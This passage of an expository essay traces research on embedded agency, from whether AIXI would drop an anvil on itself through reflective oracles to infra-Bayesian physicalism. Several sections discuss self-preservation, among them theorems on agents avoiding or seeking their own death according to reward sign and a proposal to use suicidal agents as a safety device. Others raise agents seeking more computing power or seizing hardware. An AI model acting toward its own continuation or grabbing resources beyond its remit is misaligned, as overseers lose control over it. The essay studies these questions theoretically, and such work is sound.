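where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action just taken and $e$ runs over the possible percepts. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

Martin and his co-authors prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if this shortfall were the probability of entering a permanent state with zero reward. This supports the anonymous researcher's claim that a fixed percept can represent death. Nobody has to set the reward to zero, because percepts that never arrive add nothing to the expected total reward.

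Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues consider an agent called AI$\mu$, which knows its true environment from the start. They prove that it avoids actions that mean certain death if rewards are never negative, and chooses such an action whenever it can if rewards are always negative. This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences.

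*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of how this happens. At each step, an agent can take a safe reward of 1, or try for a reward of 2 with a 50% chance of dying before it arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. The table gives the expected total for each policy, and the bottom row shows the effect of subtracting 3 from both rewards.

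| Safe reward, risky reward | Always play safe | Always take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

The agent avoids death in the first case and seeks it in the second. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable of doing so, before it became a threat to humans. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

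If the environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero, however dangerous that path is. This is because every risky environment in the hypothesis class has a safe counterpart that makes the same predictions, except that it leaves out death and scales up the other probabilities to sum to one. Each time AIXI survives a danger, the safe counterpart gains weight.

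If the true risk is 10% per step and AIXI survives 50 steps, the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to its twin falls to $0.9^{50}$, or about 1/200, of its initial value. Only AIXI's death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that.

However, AIXI doesn't have to conclude that nothing could kill it. If jumping off a cliff would be fatal and AIXI never jumps, the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it is safe make the same predictions about everything AIXI sees, so it can go on believing that jumping might be fatal. An AIXI that has survived several dangerous experiments with anvils is worse off, because each one has made it more confident that such experiments are safe.

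These results contradict Bensinger's statement in "Solomonoff Cartesianism" that AIXI can never consider the possibility of its own death, at least if missing probability means death. They don't show that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, because the self-preservation theorem assumes the agent already knows what kills it.

The interpretation is also open to dispute. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program can get stuck in a loop for reasons that have nothing to do with anvils. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. If the agent then assumes the worst, and zero is the lowest reward it could receive, it values every policy exactly as it would if the missing probability meant death. But they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

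### An AIXI that recomputes its past

In a later LessWrong post, Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop an anvil on its head. Hutter's reason is that people have historically believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. A commenter who had discussed the problem with Hutter argued more fully that an agent sees its own actions through its camera, as people see their hands while writing, and so forms a model of most of its hardware.

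Readers of Wyeth's post replied that people who believed in souls also felt pain. People who can't feel pain sometimes lose their sight, limbs or lives to injuries that others would avoid. Wyeth answered that a robot's sensors could supply pain as lower rewards, which is close to Xia's training scheme. But the role of pain weakens Bensinger's argument that a better theory must be possible because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads.

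Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time before they realised that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The standard formula determines what AIXI does only after histories it could have produced. If an engineer uses an electrode in its "brain" to make it take an action it would never have chosen, the formula doesn't determine what it does next. There are two natural ways to extend the definition.

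AIXI could accept the record of its actions as it stands. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's poor moves aren't evidence about the rules of the game, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about what electrodes do to it. Alternatively, AIXI could ignore the recorded actions and use its past percepts to recompute what it would have chosen at every step. If it would have chosen "left" but then saw its arm go right, the mismatch is a fact about the world that it has to explain. The anonymous researcher's argument about step 718 depends on this second version.

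Wyeth proves a theorem comparing the version that recomputes with an ordinary AIXI. In the first case, the recomputing agent acts in an environment while a rule corrupts its actions, possibly replacing what it tries to do with something else. In the second, an ordinary AIXI that nobody tampers with acts in a modified environment, which applies the same rule to each action after receiving it. For any environment and any such rule, every sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases, so the expected reward is also the same.

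If the rule and the original environment are computable, the modified environment belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI can then learn about tampering as it would about any other feature of its environment. Wyeth concludes that the agent deals with computable corruption optimally. This means optimally given AIXI's beliefs, which the theorem doesn't guarantee are right about anvils.

To apply the theorem to the anvil, Wyeth assumes that engineers prepare AIXI before giving it powerful motors. They let it learn about the outside world, and they tamper with its brain in ways that do no lasting damage. AIXI must also be able to see what its body does. It finds that the interference follows the laws of physics, so a program that describes the world needs few extra bits to describe the interference too. Such a program suggests that crushing the brain would permanently corrupt AIXI's actions,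 possibly leaving it with zero reward forever. AIXI therefore avoids the anvil without believing that its choices depend on its brain.

This last step is an informal argument, and Wyeth claims it only for a very good approximation of AIXI. Weaker approximations make worse choices and might interpret their own past mistakes as corruption. They might then seek more computing power to reduce the corruption, but Wyeth couldn't prove this. A commenter pointed out that an approximation could probably learn how losing computing power affects it, but that predicting the effects of a large upgrade would be much harder. Wyeth agreed that self-improvement was an open question.

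The theorem also covers only altered actions. The agent recomputes its past from stored percepts, so it relies on those percepts being accurate. Bensinger objected in the dialogue that AIXI could never doubt that its memories would survive damage to its body, and Wyeth's result does not answer that objection.

### What AIXI still cannot believe

In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares discussed a cosmic ray that might flip a bit in AIXI*tl*'s code. Soares thought AIXI*tl* might notice that the contents of its memory match its reasoning, but wouldn't pay a penny to protect them, because it assumes it will keep reasoning the same way whatever happens to the hardware.

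One commenter resisted this argument until they tried to imagine the most faithful simulation of AIXI's body that its hypothesis class would allow. The simulation can include a signal's path from the camera to the simulated computer's input. But AIXI's planning formula supplies the action from outside the simulation, so the simulated computer never determines it. Even if a laser cut the simulated computer in half, the formula would still supply actions.

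A program can make those actions useless after the cut, as V_V's example with the AGENT subroutine showed, and that may be enough to make AIXI protect its computer. But a program can't represent the cut as something that stops AIXI from choosing, and this part of Bensinger's claim still holds. AIXI can have accurate beliefs about everything the computer does, and can expect its influence to end when the computer breaks, but no hypothesis available to it identifies the computer's activity with its own reasoning. Wyeth and Hutter likewise describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, because it believes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

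The prediction that AIXI would drop the anvil is much less certain. It depends on the universal machine, the range of rewards, what AIXI has experienced, and how its designers extend AIXI's definition to actions it didn't choose. With careful preparation, AIXI might quite reliably avoid dropping an anvil on itself.

The missing hypothesis is most likely to matter during the preparation. Bensinger says he can learn what a drug might do to him by studying mice and other people, because he thinks of himself as one mind among many. AIXI has no such belief. It can't even model an identical twin exactly, because an environment that contains another AIXI falls outside the class of environments AIXI considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

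A reader of the dialogue thought that several AIXI*tl*s might avoid this problem if they could watch one another and read one another's inputs. After enough time, each might find that the simplest explanation of its own inputs also covered the others'. If an anvil then fell on one of them and its inputs turned to garbage, the rest would have a reason to avoid anvils. No one has proved that they would conclude this. Wyeth's agent learns about its hardware when someone interferes with its actions, and he wasn't sure whether it could learn the same thing just by observing that computers exist.

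## How the problem passed into embedded agency research

One commenter on "Bridge Collapse" suggested that Cartesian AIs might be useful, because an AI that couldn't conceive of modifying itself would probably improve itself more slowly. If it tried to seize more computing power, it might also overwrite its own hardware by mistake, like a fuse blowing. Bensinger replied that he expected such AIs to be too limited ever to become generally intelligent. He feared that they were "shiny objects" distracting the researchers who cared most about simple, transparent designs with stable goals, and this worried him more than any danger from the AIs themselves. While those researchers worked on a dead end, a less careful project might succeed by searching for anything that worked.

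Yudkowsky gave a more technical reason in the same discussion. He didn't want an AI like Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own rules, because a system that modifies itself haphazardly has no stable properties that anyone can specify. An AI that rewrites itself deliberately needs a model of how it works and of what each change would do. Bensinger had just pointed out that a Cartesian AI has no hypotheses about either. Yudkowsky's reason is the better one because it doesn't depend on guessing which ideas will attract researchers.

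### Soares's two problems

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) made the problem part of MIRI's research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein explained their approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew from his description what they were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally exact description of the problem an intelligent machine faces in the physical world.

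Hutter thought AIXI had already provided one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explained why it hadn't, starting with prediction. Each of the three ingredients of Solomonoff's problem becomes unclear once the predictor is part of what it predicts.

| Ingredient | Solomonoff's problem | When the agent is part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Possible environments | Every program | Only worlds that contain the agent, but nobody has defined "contain" |
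| Score | How well the agent predicts the next bit | Unclear, because the agent could build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict |
| Starting weights | Shorter programs count for more | Unclear, because nobody has defined simplicity for whole worlds |

Limiting the predictor to programs with a bounded running time doesn't help. Suppose it considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps between one observation and the next. To consider them all, the predictor itself has to run for more than $t$ steps, and so does any world that contains it. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of zero to every such world.

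Soares's other problem concerns action, and he illustrated it with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box that contains ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very large amount of computation. The box has a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets nothing, whichever action it chose.

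No environment in the cybernetic agent model can represent this game, because an environment program reads only the agent's actions. An agent that thinks briefly before taking one prize sends the same symbol as an agent that thinks until it overheats and then takes one prize, but the first should receive a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0.

Soares announced the report on LessWrong under the username So8res, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015). A reader there suggested giving the agent sensors that detect its own heat, so that it could learn which actions make it hot. Soares agreed that this might work for some agents, but thought AIXI*tl* would almost certainly fail because it can't consider computing less for a few steps. This seems right, since AIXI*tl* chooses only what to output, not how long to compute. The deeper difficulty is that nobody had defined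 a measure of intelligence in which an agent's heat could affect its score.

A full account of action also has to cover goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to make diamond, meaning carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Scoring the agent requires finding the carbon atoms inside a program that describes a universe. If the program describes quantum fields, it may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. Soares called this problem ontology identification.

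### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reorganised most of MIRI's agenda around two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every game he might be playing in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, consists of the same sort of parts, and has no fixed channels for input and output. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy equally well. They divided the task into four overlapping subproblems:

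- decision theory, or what it means for Emmy to choose the best action when her choice is just another fact about the world
- embedded world-models, or how she can represent a world that is too big to fit in her head
- robust delegation, or how she can build a more intelligent successor that still pursues her goals
- subsystem alignment, or how she can keep parts of herself from working against the whole

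The decision problem shows that removing the barrier between agent and world creates a difficulty. An agent that knows its own source code can take $5 or $10, and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof that one choice pays more. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 does, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the statement therefore *is* provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

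AIXI can't make this mistake, because it never has a proof of what it will do. It feeds each possible action into its environment programs. Bensinger wanted agents to understand themselves as physical processes, but such an agent still needs a sound way to consider actions it won't take.

Demski and Garrabrant placed naturalized induction among the problems of embedded world-models. They described Bensinger's bridge hypotheses as one possible structure for such models but doubted it was the right one, remarking that it isn't how they imagine babies learning. This structure also requires each hypothesis to describe the world from no particular point of view, which they thought was perhaps strange.

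Demski and Garrabrant were also more cautious than Bensinger about the practical stakes. He had presented Cartesianism as an engineering problem, illustrated by robots that fall into volcanoes. They said that in most cases they weren't trying to connect research problems to particular failures of future AI systems. They thought the basic concepts of agency were confused, and that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems while still relying on those concepts. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on AIXI dropping an anvil on itself, but it is also much harder to test.

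### How much came from "Bridge Collapse"

The citations show that Bensinger's series influenced this work, but they are to *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, not "Bridge Collapse". Soares and Fallenstein cite the post when they introduce naturalized induction, and Demski and Garrabrant cite it for the bridging hypothesis. Soares's announcement links to it as further reading, along with his own *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. Soares's report doesn't cite Bensinger at all.

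"Bridge Collapse" may have spread the word "Cartesian", which Kosoy, Wyeth and Hutter all use for agents such as AIXI. Their use of the word is weak evidence that it came from "Bridge Collapse", since anyone might compare a mind outside the world to Descartes's view of the mind. MIRI's researchers could also have learned the arguments directly from Yudkowsky.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had treated the subject formally in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), before any of Bensinger's posts. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the environment's tape, and the environment can change those bits like any others. "Bridge Collapse" doesn't cite them, but MIRI's researchers knew their work. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares published a paper on self-reference in "self-improving space-time embedded intelligence".

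Orseau and Ring's model removes the barrier more thoroughly than bridge hypotheses do, but it leaves the hardest questions to a designer who considers the universe from outside and picks the best agent to put in it. Soares objected that the designer first needs a probability distribution over environments, and choosing that distribution is much of the problem of naturalized induction. Wyeth and Hutter thought the model assumed too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

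### Putting AIXI in its own hypothesis class

A less drastic approach is to keep AIXI and enlarge the set of environments it can consider. None of its hypotheses can contain AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Giving the hypotheses an oracle, a device that answers questions no computer can, normally recreates the problem, because the oracle answers questions about ordinary machines but not about machines that use the oracle.

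Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Their oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a machine asks whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always says "yes", the machine prints 0, and if it always says "no", the machine prints 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle says "yes" half the time, the machine prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random in that case.

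Fallenstein and her co-authors pointed out that a version of Solomonoff induction with this oracle could predict an environment that contained the predictor. Researchers at MIRI then built a reflective version of AIXI, which belongs to its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A reflective oracle is limit-computable, so there is a procedure for reflective AIXI whose answers improve the longer it runs. Nobody has shown that an equally good procedure exists for the original AIXI.

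Reflective AIXI can therefore believe that the world contains an agent like itself, but it still has unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant object that it automatically knows every consequence of its beliefs, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world. It also has no reason to want faster hardware, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement. The theory can't handle the Heating Up game either, because it assumes that thinking uses no resources.

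### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter also analysed what they consider the most obvious way to embed AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and treats its actions as given. Their *joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. The agent's actions then become evidence about the world, because a hypothesis that predicted an action gains weight when the agent takes it.

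Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent sends a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI quickly learns to predict this. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction for some infinite sequence of actions, because however long the copying has gone on, there are later steps at which it gives the correct bit a probability well below 1.

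They also prove that a standard correction fixes this. The probabilities of the possible next symbols again total less than 1, and if one scales them up to total 1, joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. The uncorrected joint AIXI therefore lacked confidence because it kept giving weight to programs that print the action and then stop, which on Martin and colleagues' interpretation means that it kept expecting to die. If it had been expecting the wrong bit instead, scaling up would not have fixed the problem.

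Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The bad sequence is uncomputable, and an adversary has to choose it. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case because joint AIXI's own actions fall outside its hypothesis class, but joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence. They thought the correction probably doesn't extend to stochastic environments, but they didn't know.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a predictor that has a reflective oracle. The rule "the percept copies the action" predicts percepts but not actions, so it is an incomplete hypothesis about the history. The oracle makes it possible to complete the rule with the predictor's own forecasts of the actions, and the result belongs to the predictor's hypothesis class. The rule's total advantage over the predictor, measured in bits, then can't exceed the length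 of the rule's description. If the description took 20 bits, for example, the predictor could give the correct percept a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, whoever chose the actions. The same reasoning covers probabilistic rules.

Self-prediction matters most when there are several agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group at Google working with Hutter, starts from a circular problem. For two agents to learn to predict each other, each needs a hypothesis class that contains the other's policy. But adding Bob's policy to Ann's class changes what Ann does, so Bob has to add her new policy to his class, which changes what Bob does, and so on. The paper proves that there is a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that avoids this circularity because it can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The paper offers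 this inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles.

Agents built on it can behave quite differently from the agents of standard game theory. Suppose two copies of an AI each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A standard agent defects, since it gets more that way whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice cooperates, since it expects to get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The preference for short programs makes agents more likely to expect this, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

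Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way. The more important limitation for Bensinger's problem is that a "universe" here still produces a history of actions and percepts, so the agent predicts its own actions without needing a description of the hardware that produces them.

### The objection from updateless decision theory

One reader of "Solomonoff Cartesianism" asked Bensinger whether he was spending a lot of time writing up a problem that had already been solved. The reader had attended two MIRI workshops on decision theory and believed that updateless decision theory dealt with it. The reader argued that a decision is a logical fact about what some algorithm outputs, and that logical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one.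 An agent can likewise ask what would follow, in every universe it cares about, if its own algorithm gave a certain output. It may be unsure which physical systems run that algorithm, just as it may be unsure whether some computer is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat. Any general intelligence has to handle that kind of uncertainty, so the reader saw no need for special hypotheses about agents and their experiences.

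Another reader explained how this would solve the anvil problem. The agent would predict that dropping the anvil destroys much of what depends on its decisions, and would normally count that as a bad outcome.

The reply in the thread was that updateless decision theory might supply one aspect of the bridge. But the theory left open which universes to consider, how to recognise one's own computation in them, and how to reason with a model much smaller than the world. It was also unclear how to revise an agent's policy when a new sensor gives it a new kind of input.

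The objector agreed that the choice of universes was unsolved, but suggested that some of the other answers might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Bensinger answered that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or we learn something new from it. Demski and Garrabrant later added that the theory needs an earlier self that can foresee every possible situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

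Even if the objector was right that bridge hypotheses are unnecessary, an agent still has to locate itself in the world, and nobody in the thread had a method for doing that.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel proposed such a method in 2021. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained the motivation to Filan with the example of an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel, so that every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent can take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of its input. A physicist would find this absurd, because it makes the laws of nature depend on one particular camera, and specifying that camera would take many bits.

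Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, without reference to the agent's senses. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code is running. It should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

The bridge transform does the searching by taking a hypothesis about how the physical state of the universe relates to the outputs of programs, and adding an account of which programs the universe is running. Roughly speaking, the universe is running a program if and only if a different output would have required a different physical state. Suppose that, under a hypothesis, a screen shows whatever number a certain program outputs. If the program had output a different number, the screen would have shown that number instead, so the universe is running the program.

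This test fails with ordinary probabilities. If a hypothesis gives a definite probability to every combination of outputs and physical states, no output is free to vary, and the transform's result is that the universe is running more or less every program. Kosoy told a reader that the answer to whether the universe is running 2+2 is always yes. The hypothesis has to leave some outputs open without giving them probabilities.

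Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy and Appel build on, does this by replacing a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent chooses the action whose expected result is best under the least favourable distribution in the set. This also helps an agent that is too small to model its whole world. Suppose every second bit it receives follows a simple rule, and the other bits come from a process it can't represent. If the agent uses a single distribution that is wrong about the other bits, it may fail to learn even the simple rule, but a set that leaves those bits open lets it learn the rule and ignore them.

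This theory comes closest to what Bensinger asked for. The hypotheses describe worlds, the agent is a process in them, and a definition replaces the hand-made bridge. But the agent has to be given its source code, whereas Cai could in principle discover how its hardware worked. Kosoy told Filan that she didn't yet have a good solution for several agents reasoning about one another, though she suspected that physicalism wasn't necessary for that. She also described modifying an agent as a special case of destroying it. That makes sense for an agent defined by its code, but it doesn't tell the agent which modifications to accept. That was the question that had made Yudkowsky want a naturalistic theory.
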